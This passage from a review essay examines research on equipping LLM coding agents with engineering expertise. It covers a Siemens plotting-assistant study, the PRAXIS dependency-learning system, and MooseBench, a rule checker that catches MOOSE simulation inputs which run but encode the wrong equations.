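Among the full system's plots, the evaluators disagreed most about the 2D relation plot for the battery. If they scored in whole numbers, only one set of scores fits its average and standard deviation: six 3s, two 2s, two 1s and two 0s. Some thought it showed the wrong quantities, while others liked the correlation figures printed on it. By the same arithmetic, one person gave the motor plot with the flat lines the top score of 3.

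Claude's scores did not show this disagreement. It gave the full system 3 every time, and its scores for the two systems differed by 2.8 points, compared with 1.75 for people's scores. It gave the retrieval-only plot for the suspension arm 0 because the plot compared a variable with a response instead of an objective. People gave that plot 1.42 on average. Ulan uulu and colleagues conclude that AI assessors could replace people in quick tests of new versions, partly because Claude agreed completely with people on code validity. That agreement is weak evidence because every script was valid.

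In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*, Bakshi, Wang and Shahid (2026) asked ten people and five models to choose between two valid charts of the same data, for 24 pairs. Each model answered repeatedly, so the researchers could compare its certainty with how much the people agreed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more certain than the human panel on all 24 pairs, whereas a well-calibrated predictor would be more certain on about 11. An AI assessor may therefore be useful for catching an axis that reaches 1E+99, but it is a poor guide where reasonable people prefer different plots.

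### Problems with the comparison

The researchers describe the result as a 206 per cent improvement and the plots as expert-level in every case. The gain was 1.75 points on a scale of 0 to 3, which sounds less impressive, and percentage gains are unstable when the baseline is close to zero. For the motor, the reported improvement is 614 per cent, but it would have been 1,700 per cent if the evaluator who gave the flat lines a 3 had given them a 0. The specialist's own comparison also contradicts the claim that every plot was expert-level, since the human plots contained insights that the system's plots lacked.

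Having twelve evaluators makes the ratings of each plot more reliable, but they rated only five pairs of plots, which the researchers selected from a larger number of tests. The evaluators apparently saw one script per system for each scenario. The low spread in some scores therefore means that they agreed about one plot, and doesn't show how often the system would produce one as good if someone repeated the request.

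The study is also a company's evaluation of its own system. The first author works at Siemens, which gave him access to the experts and internal data. The team that develops the program rated the plots too, but those results are confidential. The researchers don't report whether the evaluators knew which system had made each plot, and they don't name the language model, so others cannot repeat the test.

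The "code correctness" scores add little, because a script could earn all four points and still plot the wrong data. The points are for concise code, adequate comments, error handling and no unused variables. The full system averaged 3.0 out of 4 and retrieval alone 2.3.

The comparison's main weakness is its baseline, which had manuals and examples but no expert rules. The results therefore show that the classifier, functions and guidelines helped together, but not how much each contributed. A third system with all the rules pasted into the prompt would have tested whether the functions and the classifier were worth building.

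### Other attempts to write down expertise

Several other groups have run parts of the missing comparison. In *SciVisAgentSkills*, Ai, Miao and colleagues (2026) wrote guidance for four scientific visualisation tools, then refined it after watching agents make mistakes. It covers software versions, correct calls and practical advice, such as saving an image of the plot without the surrounding program window. They tested two agents with and without the guidance on 108 tasks. On the widely used ParaView, it raised Claude Code's score from 63 to 74 out of 100, although more than 95 per cent of the agent's runs had already finished without errors without it. As at Siemens, the guidance mostly improved the content of the results. Across all tools the gains ranged from 3 to 28 points, and the smallest were within the normal variation between runs.

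Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *CATVis*, tested a system that plots simulated flow through turbines and compressors by connecting ready-made operations. They started with simple examples, then added rules for connecting operations, descriptions of each operation, its parameters and finally the user's data. With these additions, the number of missing or superfluous operations gradually fell, in some cases to zero, but errors in settings such as the camera position remained. They tested five cases with one model, DeepSeek-V3. Because they added the knowledge in a fixed order, the gain from each addition depends on the ones before it.

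The rules in *CATVis* concern which operations fit together, and much of that can be documented. Professional judgement may be harder to document. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, required an agent to read solver tutorials before writing its simulation, which raised its success rate from 81 to 96 per cent on 110 tasks in OpenFOAM, a fluid simulator. On 45 tasks in PyChrono, which simulates moving machinery, the rate rose only from 49 to 56 per cent. Shi and Zhang's explanation is that the difficulty in OpenFOAM was recalling syntax, while in PyChrono it was setting up the right model.

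*KUPAS MASTER* (2026) is closer to the Siemens method because it draws on interviews as well as work records, from 20 practitioners in various professions. It stores each rule with its evidence and the conditions under which it applies, and keeps negative examples. On 177 questions, the model alone scored 70.6 out of 100, compared with 79.8 with retrieval from the raw records and 89.6 with the organised rules. Although the company that sells the platform ran the test, the gain over retrieval was far smaller than the one at Siemens, which suggests the Siemens figure depends heavily on how badly the baseline did on a few plots.

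Guidance written by a model does not seem to be a substitute for guidance from people. In *SkillsBench* (2026), human-curated guidance raised agents' pass rates by 18 to 25 percentage points, while guidance the agents wrote themselves lowered pass rates by 8 to 12 points compared with no guidance.

Company procedures can have the same gaps as manuals. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) describes an agent built at GKN Aerospace to prepare load data for the structural analysis of a jet-engine part. The agent reads the company's written procedure and decides on the steps, while a tested program does the calculations. During development, the researchers had to add steps that the procedure left out because experienced engineers take them for granted. They then gave the agent data in imperial units and a new correction factor of 1.04 for some of the forces. A conventional script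 would have run with both changes and given wrong loads. The agent handled them correctly in all ten repeated runs. This is evidence of consistency that the Siemens study lacks, though only for one task.

The practice of putting calculations in code and expert judgement in text is spreading faster than the evidence for it. Chandrasekhar, Barkley and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Engineering Skills*, published 33 packages for tasks from bolt sizing to 3D printing. In each, scripts do the calculations and a text file describes the judgements an experienced engineer would make, such as which inputs to ask for and where a method stops being valid. They have not yet compared agents with and without the packages.

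## PRAXIS: dependencies that a component's own interface does not show

The experts at Siemens could state their plotting rules when the researchers asked. Other rules involve two components. For example, the power flow must be recalculated after the village script switches off a cable. Large programs contain many such implicit dependencies, and a model given only the component it is working on has no sign of them.

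### Why similarity search misses them

When a dependency is implicit, the relevant passage describes a different component, so it bears little resemblance to the request and similarity search ranks it low. *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding* (Paipuru, 2026) gives an example from a small Python web application. A developer asks for a new `logger` parameter in `BaseRepository`, the class that the program's database classes build on. The file `database.py` creates objects of those classes, so it must supply the new parameter, but the request contains nothing that points to that file.

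Paipuru wrote 30 tasks for this application, ten of them with hidden links like this one, and ran the coding agent Claude Code on them in three setups. In the first, the agent had only its usual tools. In the second, the prompt also listed the ten files that best matched the request by keyword. In the third, the agent could query a dependency graph, which links two files if one imports the other, inherits from it or creates its objects. The table gives the average share of the necessary files that the agent opened or edited.

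| Help | Files findable by keyword | Files linked by a chain of imports | Hidden links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual tools only | 90% | 80% | 76% |
| Keyword ranking | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Dependency graph | 89% | 76% | 99% |

The graph helped only with the hidden links. On the tasks with import chains, the agent never queried it in 30 runs, although the prompt told it to do so before editing. On the hidden-link tasks, it queried the graph every time, after Paipuru had improved the prompt. The 99 per cent is partly a result of how Paipuru chose these tasks, because he selected ones where the graph led to the files. Opening a file also doesn't guarantee that the agent will change it correctly. The application is small, with only about 3,500 lines.

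Le-Anh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language*, found that keyword and embedding search also missed 40 to 60 per cent of the functions, classes and variables that a new function in a larger Python project depended on. They stored every function and class whole instead of cutting files into chunks, and trained a small model to predict which ones the new function would need. They kept keyword search too, because it finds similar code that shows how to use the components. With this combination, a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat one with 7 billion that used existing search methods.

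*Graph RAG-Tool Fusion* (Lumer and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division of work for agents that choose among many tools. Similarity search finds the main tool, and a program then follows recorded links to that tool's dependencies, which are often unrelated to it in meaning. These methods all rely on links that someone has recorded or that a program can read from the code.

### A retrieval engine that runs and fails every test

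Jiang and colleagues describe a failure that such links did not prevent. They asked OpenHands, an open-source coding agent running on the model DeepSeek-V3.2, to write a function called `_create_rag_instance`, which builds a retrieval engine and sets up its callbacks. Callbacks are functions that the engine will call later, for example to get an answer from a language model. The agent received the source code of everything the original function uses.

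The agent's function built the configuration, defined the callbacks in the style of the surrounding code and returned the engine. It ran without errors but failed every test because it left out two steps.

One concerned the project's prompt template, which another component applies to every query before embedding it. The document chunks need the same template for the vectors to be comparable, but the agent embedded them without it. The call was valid because the embedding function accepts any text, but it made the search results worse.

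The other concerned a shared registry called `llm_router`. The agent handed its language-model callback to the engine, which needs nothing more. But two other stages of the project, which split up queries and compose answers, look up their callback in the router. Because the agent had not registered it there, they silently used a default model and gave wrong results. In simplified form, the code should have looked like this:

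```
texts = [template.format(text=t) for t in texts]   # missing
vectors = embed(texts)
engine = build_engine(llm=answer)
llm_router.register(answer)                        # missing
```

### Why the right source code was not enough

OpenHands solved 19 per cent of tasks, and about 23 per cent when it was given all the true dependencies. Letting it also explore the project and summarise what it had learned about these dependencies added only about one more percentage point.

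A list of what a function uses leaves out the code that relies on the function. For `_create_rag_instance`, the list omits the stages that look up their callback in the router and the component that prepares the queries, because the function never calls them. This omitted code is the reason both missing steps are needed. An agent can read the router's code without learning that this function has to register something there.

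The agent never looked for either rule, and its log shows no sign that it considered whether information was missing, so a better search tool would not have helped. The code that prepares the queries uses the template, so a reader could work out the rule by comparing the two sides, but would first have to know that the comparison was necessary. Jiang and colleagues call such rules tacit knowledge and write that they exist only in developers' minds, which is too strong for this case.

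### How PRAXIS learns the rules

PRAXIS has an agent practise on a project's existing code before it starts on real tasks. A program first builds a dependency graph of the project's functions, linking two functions if one calls the other or uses data that the other produces.

PRAXIS then selects functions for the agent to practise on: those with logic specific to the project, those that many others call and those that call many others. A language model writes a description and test inputs for each one. PRAXIS keeps a function only if the inputs exercise more than 80 per cent of its lines. It deletes the function's body, and the agent rewrites it from the description. A program runs the original and new versions on the same inputs and reports all differences, and the agent has up to three rounds to remove them. If differences remain, PRAXIS shows the agent the original.

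After each exercise, the agent writes notes on what it got wrong. Each note contains a rule, the situation in which it applies, the evidence for it and a confidence score from 0 to 1. PRAXIS attaches the note to the practised function and copies it along the links of the graph, in both directions and up to four steps, wherever a model judges it relevant. For example, if the agent practises on the stage that splits up queries and learns that this stage depends on the router, the note can spread to the router in one step and to functions that register callbacks there in the next.

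When two notes give the same rule, PRAXIS merges them and raises the rule's confidence score. Scores of 0.7 and 0.6 combine to give 1 − (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.88. The formula treats the notes as independent evidence, although the same model wrote both and could have made the same mistake twice.

At the start of a real task, the agent automatically receives the notes attached to functions that call the one it has to write. Whenever it then searches, opens or edits code, the tool's reply includes any notes on that code with a confidence score of at least 0.7. PRAXIS can also adjust the scores after each task. A score of 0.75 rises to 0.80 if the task succeeds and falls to 0.60 if it fails, so a correct note can drop below the threshold because the task failed for another reason.

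Whether a note reaches the agent still depends on where the agent looks. In the tests, the researchers hid the original version of every function the agent had to write, so the graph could not contain links from that function to the code it uses. A note about the router would reach the agent only if the agent opened the router's code or if the note had also spread to another function whose notes the agent received.

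### Results on 131 functions

The main benchmark, *KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), comes from an overlapping team and consists of 131 functions from 25 software projects. An agent solves a task if the function it writes passes all the tests. All systems in the table ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, and the counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| System | Tasks solved | Share |
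|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without an agent | 14 | 10.7% |
| OpenHands | 25 | 19.1% |
| OpenCode | 32 | 24.4% |
| Trace2Skill | 33 | 25.2% |
| SWE-Agent | 34 | 26.0% |
| OpenCollab | 36 | 27.5% |
| OpenHands with PRAXIS | 42 | 32.1% |

Trace2Skill also learns from an agent's earlier work, but it turns the lessons into general skills that aren't tied to particular code. SWE-Exp, another such system, solved only 8 per cent, which the researchers attribute to vague lessons that weren't checked for quality.

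PRAXIS solved 17 more tasks than OpenHands alone but only six more than OpenCollab, a lead that Jiang and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 16.7 per cent. Their significance test covers the average share of tests passed, not the number of tasks solved, so chance may account for part of the six-task lead.

They also removed or replaced one part of PRAXIS at a time. The system solved 36 tasks when the agent took its notes from reading the code instead of practising, 37 when it found notes by embedding search, 37 without the graph, and 38 with notes in plain text instead of the four-part form. No single part, including the graph, accounts for most of the gain over OpenHands.

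The effect varied greatly between models. With PRAXIS, GPT-5.5 solved 56 tasks instead of 21, but Qwen3.6-Plus solved only 36 instead of 34. The researchers suggest that strong models with little training in these fields benefit most, although three models are too few to test this. They did not compare PRAXIS with Claude Code. In the benchmark's own paper, Claude Code averaged 34.2 per cent over four fields, or about 28 per cent if each task counts equally, but it ran on a different model.

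Two engineers rated 75 of the notes, which averaged 4.3 out of 5 for truthfulness and 3.6 for how easily the engineers could trace the evidence. The agent used notes in 41 of 50 sampled tasks, and the notes contributed meaningfully in 36 of those 41.

### How far the tested code resembles an engineering tool's

The functions in *KOCO-BENCH* belong to software for training, running and speeding up AI models. They use frameworks created after March 2024, so public examples are scarce, as they are for many engineering tools. The components also depend on one another in ways that show only when the program runs. When Jiang, Li and colleagues had Claude Code write whole projects, most failures came from unstated assumptions of this kind, and components that were correct individually did not work together. In another task, a model combined scores for single tokens with scores for whole answers,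 a mistake like mixing up kilowatts and megawatts.

The agents in these tests could read all the source code, but an engineer using a commercial simulator often has only a manual and some examples. PRAXIS also needs existing functions that it can run many times and compare with a new version. A simulation may take hours to run, and the comparison would need a tolerance because two correct runs may differ in the last digits. PRAXIS would suit a company's own collection of scripts or components, such as ASML's garages, better than the simulator itself.

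Jiang and colleagues also tested PRAXIS on *AInsteinBench* (Duston, Xin and colleagues, 2025), whose subjects are closer to engineering. Its 244 tasks come from six scientific programs, including OpenMM, which simulates molecules, and AMReX, a framework for simulations on grids. PRAXIS raised the share of solved tasks from 27 to 31 per cent, and from 19 to 27 per cent on the hardest ones. In this benchmark, however, agents change a program's source code instead of writing scripts for it. Duston, Xin and colleagues found that many failed changes looked reasonable and ran stably but were scientifically wrong, such as one that did not conserve the number of electrons.

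### Searching by behaviour

*Context-as-AI-Service* (Gawde, Repantis and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Meta that used similarity search to find hidden links, with more success than the earlier results would suggest. The service indexes a project's source code, tests, examples and documentation, and combines keyword and embedding search. An agent queries it while checking documentation for errors. The researchers tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a private software kit of about 200 files.

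In one trial, the agent checked the comments in a 900-line file. With its usual tools it found five missing comments and no wrong ones. With the service it also found four existing comments that were wrong or incomplete. One said that a function removes an object and frees its resources, but another component delays the removal until the next processing cycle. The agent found this with the query "deferred removal semantics", which describes the behaviour without naming the function.

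In the other trial, the agent checked a tutorial that had already passed an automatic review of 17 technical claims, and the service helped it find four more problems. In one, the tutorial built a touchable object from a mesh, a surface made of small polygons. The kit automatically gives simple shapes such as boxes the component that detects contact, but it does not do this for meshes. Pointing at the object would therefore work, while touching it could fail without an error.

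The agent also finished 22 and 34 per cent faster with the service. But the researchers counted only problems that they had confirmed by hand and that the agent had missed without the service, so the results don't show how often the service misleads an agent.

The agent probably succeeded largely because its task was to review. A reviewer has to doubt each statement, which gives the agent a reason to ask when an object is actually removed. The agent that built the retrieval engine had no such reason. Similarity search can find a hidden dependency if the query describes it, but an agent writing new code rarely knows what to describe.

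### Linking outputs to parameters

*In-N-Out* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2025) records a narrower kind of dependency. Its graph links two functions when a value returned by one can serve as a parameter of the other. Two experienced developers judged the links for 550 functions from everyday services such as music, email and payments. In the larger of the two collections, programs first reduced 1.9 million possible pairs to about 49,000, and the developers kept about 33,000 of those.

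The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o mini could find the function that supplies a missing value. In the larger collection, it succeeded in 57 per cent of cases when similarity search alone chose the candidates, and in 83 per cent when the search moved linked functions to the top. With a graph that another model had built from the documentation, it succeeded in 73 per cent.

The links also helped with complete tasks, though less consistently. GPT-4o's score rose from 50 to 60 per cent on airline bookings but only from 61 to 63 per cent on retail tasks. In one booking, the agent needed a passenger's date of birth but entered the flight's departure date. After the researchers added a note that `get_user_details` returns the date of birth, the agent called that function first.

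A graph like this would not have prevented the retrieval engine's failure, because no parameter was missing. It also can't show that a pandapower script must call `runpp` between switching off a cable and reading the result table, because `runpp` updates the state of the grid and returns no value that the next line needs.

### Rules in neither the code nor the request

Some rules are not in the project at all. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), a separate team from the one behind PRAXIS, studied how models fail on real bug reports and feature requests. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 each attempt 100 of these, all from public Python projects, three times. Of the 900 attempts, 243 failed, and they examined every failure by hand.

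The models usually found the right place in the code. Only 17 failures came from overlooking other places that also needed the change. In the web framework Django, for instance, the models added a parameter to a group of related classes but missed a class in a separate folder for the PostgreSQL database. A dependency graph with links for inheritance would show that class.

Other failures involved pairs of operations that have to match. In one case, Claude changed how the astronomy library Astropy writes a table but not how it reads one, so the library could not read its own output. PRAXIS's shared-data links are meant to catch dependencies like this, since the reading function uses what the writing function produces.

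In 40 failures, the code was reasonable but the tests required something that was not in the request. One report described a crash with a `TypeError`, but the tests also required the program to handle a `ValueError`. All three models could already handle both errors, and did so once the researchers warned them that reports may be incomplete and tests may cover more cases.

Hints did not help where the models did not know the relevant rule. The largest group of failures in understanding the task, 44 attempts, came from misreading the request or not knowing the field. One task concerned replies to web requests for only a page's headers. Gemini removed the body of the reply but left a header that could give the wrong length. The developers' fix removed that header too, following a web standard that the report did not explain. Jiang, Huang and colleagues recommend letting agents search official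 specifications for such rules.

PRAXIS could learn a rule from outside the project only if existing code already followed it. In Pasimodo, an agent that practised on the example of a bursting dam could learn the formula for the speed of sound, but it would have no way to discover that the formula doesn't apply to oil in a pump.

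## MOOSE: simulations that run but solve the wrong equations

PRAXIS finds an agent's mistakes by running the agent's new function and the original on the same inputs, but a simulation of a new design has no original to compare with. For MOOSE, Song and colleagues built a program that instead reads the equations from the input file and compares them with the ones the engineer wanted. They used it to count how often language models write inputs that run but describe the wrong problem.

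### An input file as a list of terms

A MOOSE input file consists of named blocks. *MOOSE Workshop* (2026), a course from Idaho National Laboratory, where MOOSE began, lists six that every basic file needs: the mesh, the variables to solve for, the kernels, the boundary conditions, the solver settings and the outputs. A kernel represents one term of an equation. The engineer lists a kernel for each term, and MOOSE adds them up.

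The course's running example is water flowing through a pipe packed with steel spheres. The pressure is 4,000 pascals at the inlet and zero at the outlet. By Darcy's law, the speed of slow flow through a porous material is proportional to the pressure gradient. Since water neither appears nor disappears inside the filter, the pressure *p* must satisfy this equation, which ignores gravity:

−∇ · ((*K*/*μ*) ∇*p*) = 0

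*K* is the permeability, which measures how easily the material lets a fluid through, and *μ* is the fluid's viscosity. The finite-element method does not solve the equation in this form. It multiplies it by a test function *ψ*, integrates over the filter and rearranges the result into two integrals:

∫ ∇*ψ* · (*K*/*μ*) ∇*p* dΩ − ∫ *ψ* (*K*/*μ*) ∇*p* · *n* dΓ = 0

The first integral covers the filter's volume Ω. The second covers its surface Γ, where *n* points outwards, and depends on how much water crosses the surface. In the input file, a kernel represents the first integral, and the boundary conditions deal with the second. The main blocks might look like this, with the course's pressures and the material values from an example by Song and colleagues:

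```
[Kernels]
  [flow]
    type = DarcyFluxPressure
    variable = pressure
  []
[]
[BCs]
  [inlet]
    type = DirichletBC        # fixes the value
    variable = pressure
    boundary = left
    value = 4000
  []
  [outlet]
    type = DirichletBC
    variable = pressure
    boundary = right
    value = 0
  []
[]
[Materials]
  [filter]
    type = GenericConstantMaterial
    prop_names = conductivity   # K/mu
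    prop_values = 1e-9
  []
[]
```

The block for MOOSE's *DarcyFluxPressure* kernel does not mention *K* or *μ*. The kernel reads a material property named `conductivity`, so it has an implicit dependency on the materials block that is easy to miss. An earlier version of the paper by Song and colleagues included an example that defined `permeability` and `viscosity` separately, neither of which this kernel reads. The later version defines `conductivity`.

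The file has no boundary condition object for the pipe's wall. MOOSE's *BCs System* explains that a flux condition adds its own contribution to the sum. Where no object does so, the surface integral is zero and nothing crosses the surface, which is correct for the wall. MFEM's *Boundary Conditions*, from the manual of another finite-element library, describes the same behaviour under its usual name, a natural boundary condition.

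If a model leaves out the outlet object, however, the outlet becomes a wall too. The water can't leave, so the pressure is 4,000 pascals everywhere and nothing flows. MOOSE solves this problem without an error message because a pipe with a closed end is a valid simulation.

Song and colleagues illustrate these silent failures with five inputs that run and produce plausible pictures. Each is meant to model a substance spreading through a plate with a hole in it. One lets the edge of the hole absorb the substance when it should be sealed. Another leaves out a source, a third uses a uniform diffusivity where it should vary, a fourth solves for the final state when the request was for the change over time, and the fifth starts from the wrong concentration.

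### How many runnable inputs are wrong

The researchers built MooseBench, a benchmark of 220 requests, to measure how common such failures are. Nearly half concern heat conduction, and the rest cover porous ground, stress, permanent deformation and changes between material phases. The requests describe the physics without MOOSE's vocabulary. One of the simplest is to find the steady concentration across a thin membrane with a concentration of 1 on the bottom side and 0 on the top. For each request, the researchers wrote a reference input, sometimes adapting a public example, and their program extracted the reference equations from it.

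Three models wrote one input per request. They had no documentation and could not run MOOSE. An input counted as runnable if MOOSE finished normally, began solving before the first error, or gave no error within two seconds. This test is lenient because a solver can start and then fail to converge.

| Model | Runnable, of 220 | Violated the reference | Undecided | Satisfied the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
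| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 (41%) | 27 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 (59%) | 13 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 (60%) | 6 | 30 |

The models mostly picked the right kind of equation but made mistakes in its coefficients or boundary conditions. Of the 180 violating inputs in the table, 104 had a wrong coefficient, 83 a wrong boundary condition, 30 a missing, extra or wrong term, and 24 a wrong initial condition. Some inputs had several faults.

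Song and colleagues also compared the solutions, since a violated rule matters little if the answer is the same. They chose 98 requests in advance, ran each model's input and the reference in MOOSE, and took the largest relative difference between the two solutions at fixed sample points. Of the 294 inputs, 120 finished and could be compared. Most of the others failed, could not be matched to the reference, or covered a different region or time span.

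Of the 63 compared inputs that violated the reference, 56 were off by more than 1 per cent, and the median error was about 190 per cent. Of the 48 that satisfied it, 6 were off by more than 1 per cent, and the median error was 0.004 per cent.

Two inputs that failed the equation check still gave almost exactly the reference solution. One described a stretched bar with a rescaled diffusion equation, which is mathematically equivalent, so the violation was a false alarm. The other set the diffusivity through a parameter that MOOSE ignores, much as pandapower ignored `method='dc'`. This was a real mistake, but it did not affect the result because the solution was uniform and nothing diffused.

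Two of the satisfying inputs had the right equations but differed from the reference solutions by about 100 per cent. In both problems the concentration changed within a layer about 0.3 millimetres thick. The models' meshes had cells of 1 and 2 millimetres and the experts' had cells of 2.5 and 5. None of these meshes could resolve the layer, so the reference solutions were no more trustworthy than the models'.

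The researchers changed one rule after seeing the first comparison, which slightly weakens the comparison as an independent test. In a steady problem, the initial value of a variable is only the solver's first guess, but the checker had counted a different guess as a violation. Under the old rule, 56 of 66 violating inputs and 6 of 45 satisfying ones were off by more than 1 per cent, so the conclusion does not depend on the change.

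### The rule check, step by step

The checker is a rule check, meaning that it compares the input file with a specification without using a language model. It works in four steps.

1. **Reconstruct the problem.** The program looks up every active kernel in a table that gives its kind of term, such as diffusion, a source or a change over time. It records the variable, the region, the coefficient and any other variables involved, and follows references to materials and functions to find the actual values. It treats boundary and initial conditions similarly. Anything missing from the table goes on a list of unresolved objects.
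2. **Put it in canonical form.** Two files can describe the same problem differently. The program adds up constant coefficients of matching terms, so diffusion kernels with 0.04 and 0.06 become a single term with 0.1. It deletes explicit zero-flux conditions in diffusion problems, since leaving them out has the same effect, and explicit initial values of zero, which is MOOSE's default.
3. **Pair the items.** The program first matches the variables, by name or, if the names differ, by the kinds of term that act on them. If two variables look alike, it does not guess. It then pairs each reference term with at most one term of the same kind, variable and region, and chooses the pairing with the least serious mismatches. Boundary conditions pair up by variable and boundary.
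4. **Mark each check.** A check is *satisfied* if the items agree, with numbers equal to within one part in a million. It is *violated* if they definitely differ or if one of them is missing. It is *unresolved* if the program can't tell, for example because the value is inside a formula or because an unknown object might supply the missing term.

An input passes only if every check is satisfied and the list of unresolved objects is empty. The program also calculates a score, the Intent Fidelity Score, from the weight *w* of each check:

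score = (sum of *w* over satisfied checks) / (sum of *w* over all checks)

The researchers set the weights by judgement. Errors that change the type of equation, such as a missing time derivative, have a weight of 4. A wrong main term has a weight of 3, a wrong type of boundary condition has 2, and a wrong number has 0.7.

One MooseBench request describes a substance diffusing through a square one metre wide, with a diffusivity of 0.1 square metres per second. The concentration starts at zero and stays at zero on the left edge. A constant flux enters through the right edge, and the top and bottom are insulated. Suppose a model omits the object for the right edge and writes the diffusivity as a formula that MOOSE can't evaluate. The following result uses the researchers' weights and a simplified list of checks.

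| Check | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Term for change over time | 4.0 | Satisfied |
| Solver set to simulate change over time | 4.0 | Satisfied |
| Diffusion term | 3.0 | Satisfied |
| Diffusivity of 0.1 | 0.7 | Unresolved |
| Left edge: fixed value | 2.0 | Satisfied |
| Left edge: value of zero | 0.7 | Satisfied |
| Right edge: flux | 2.0 | Violated |

The satisfied checks add up to 13.7 out of 16.4, so the score is 0.84. Yet nothing enters the square, and the simulated concentration stays at zero everywhere. The score is useful for comparing methods over many inputs, but for a single input the engineer should look at the list of violations.

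### Testing the checker itself

Song and colleagues tested the checker by automatically altering the 220 reference inputs. They made 962 harmless rewrites, such as reordering blocks, renaming variables, splitting a diffusion term in two and moving a constant into a material. The checker's results stayed the same for all 962, but a simpler program that compared the files object by object, ignoring names and order, wrongly flagged 742.

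They also made 1,313 harmful changes, each a single error such as a doubled coefficient, a deleted term or a wrong boundary value. The checker flagged 1,286 of them and identified the correct type of violation. It marked nine doubled coefficients as unresolved, and in the other 18 cases the deletion left a file from which it could not reconstruct an equation. It passed none of the 1,313 as correct.

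To check that they had labelled the changes correctly, the researchers ran a sample in MOOSE. All 77 rewritten inputs gave the same solution as before. Of 96 harmful changes, 75 altered the solution, 5 did not, and 16 could not be compared, mostly because a steady and a time-dependent solution do not correspond point by point.

This is strong evidence that the checker applies its rules correctly, at least to single errors in well-formed files. It is weaker evidence for the rules themselves, because the program extracts the reference equations with the same table it uses for the models' files. If the table gave a kernel the wrong meaning, the error would appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. The runs in MOOSE guard against this only for the changes they covered.

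The references can also be wrong. The researchers found 38 reaction terms with the wrong sign, spread across 34 of the 220 references. A positive coefficient in a MOOSE reaction term means that the substance is being used up, and these terms had the opposite sign from what the request called for. One of the researchers' routine tests compared every reference with itself, which could never reveal such a mistake. They corrected the terms and based their later results on the corrected set.

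### Repair with the model's own specification

An engineer with a new problem has no expert reference, so the checker needs a specification from somewhere else. In the repair experiment, the model wrote it. Seven models (five from OpenAI and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3) each turned the request into a structured list of terms, conditions and coefficients, then wrote an input file from it. From that same file, each model made three separate repairs, with one attempt each:

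- **Self-checking.** The model reviewed the file against the request and its own specification.
- **Run log.** The model received MOOSE's status and log, the usual material for self-debugging.
- **Checker's report.** The model received a list of differences between the file and its own specification, with violated and unresolved checks listed separately.

A fixed program tidied every file in the same way, for example by correcting parameter names. The expert references served only to score the results.

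One report for GPT-5.4 concerned a problem that combined heat with a diffusing substance. It listed two violations: the heat diffusion coefficient was 1 instead of the specified 30, and a source that should have depended on temperature did not. It also listed several unverified items, including a cooled boundary whose type was not in the checker's table. The prompt advised the model to change unverified items only if the request required it.

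The table shows the difference in average score between repair with the report and self-checking. A positive number means the report was better. The second column gives the score of each model's specification against the expert's, and the last column repeats the comparison using the expert's specification instead of the model's.

| Model | Accuracy of its specification | Report minus self-checking, own specification | Report minus self-checking, expert specification |
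|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | −0.037 | +0.038 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.80 | +0.024 | +0.025 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.77 | −0.017 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.69 | −0.018 | +0.035 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.66 | −0.048 | +0.018 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.56 | +0.011 | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.53 | +0.024 | not tested |

When the models used their own specifications, GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3-32B did better with the report, while GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna did worse. The differences for GPT-6.1 Terra and Qwen3-14B could be due to chance. All four models the researchers tested with the expert specification did better with the report.

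In an earlier version of the study, feedback from the checker improved the results of all three main models. That version kept a repaired file only if its score against the model's own specification went up. The later experiment counted every repair, including those that made a file worse.

### Why the specification decides the result

The checker's report can do harm because it can lead the model to change a correct input file to match a wrong specification. Suppose a model misreads the diffusion request and records the right edge as insulated in the specification, but correctly includes the flux in its input file. The checker then lists the flux as an extra condition, and the model deletes it. In self-checking, the model has the same wrong specification, but it also compares the file with the request and has no list of faults to correct. The report's wording may also matter. Its standard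 text calls violations "definite mismatches", which is true of the specification but not necessarily of the request.

The table shows no tendency for the report to help the models with the best specifications. GPT-5.4 wrote the most accurate specifications but was among the models that lost most. Song and colleagues attribute the losses to particular errors that led to harmful edits, not to average accuracy.

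They tested this by correcting three models' specifications in stages. For each request, they listed every entry where the model's specification differed from the expert's, put the entries in random order, and corrected a third of them, then two thirds, then all. At each stage, the models repaired the same starting files. The table gives the average scores for self-checking and for the report.

| Share of errors corrected | GPT-5.4: self | GPT-5.4: report | GPT-5.4 mini: self | GPT-5.4 mini: report | GPT-6 Luna: self | GPT-6 Luna: report |
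|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.815 | 0.778 | 0.625 | 0.607 | 0.763 | 0.715 |
| One third | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.772 | 0.751 |
| Two thirds | 0.817 | 0.843 | 0.658 | 0.699 | 0.777 | 0.776 |
| All | 0.826 | 0.864 | 0.664 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.792 |

As more errors in the specification were corrected, self-checking improved only slightly, while repair with the report improved steadily and overtook it for all three models. For GPT-5.4 mini, repair overtook self-checking once a third of the errors were corrected, but for GPT-6 Luna, only once nearly all were. Some entries stayed uncorrected even in the last row because the program could not match them with certainty.

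The experiment with the complete expert specification suggests that a correct specification often helps more than the checker. With self-checking alone, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 0.625 to 0.754 when it received the expert specification, and the checker's report added only another 0.035. The expert specification also helped GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna more than the report did, while the two gains were about equal for GPT-5.4.

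A wrong specification can also cause a failure that a repair experiment does not show. If the model misreads the request and writes both the specification and the input file from that misreading, the two agree. The checker tests only whether they match, not whether either describes what the engineer meant, so it passes a simulation of the wrong problem.

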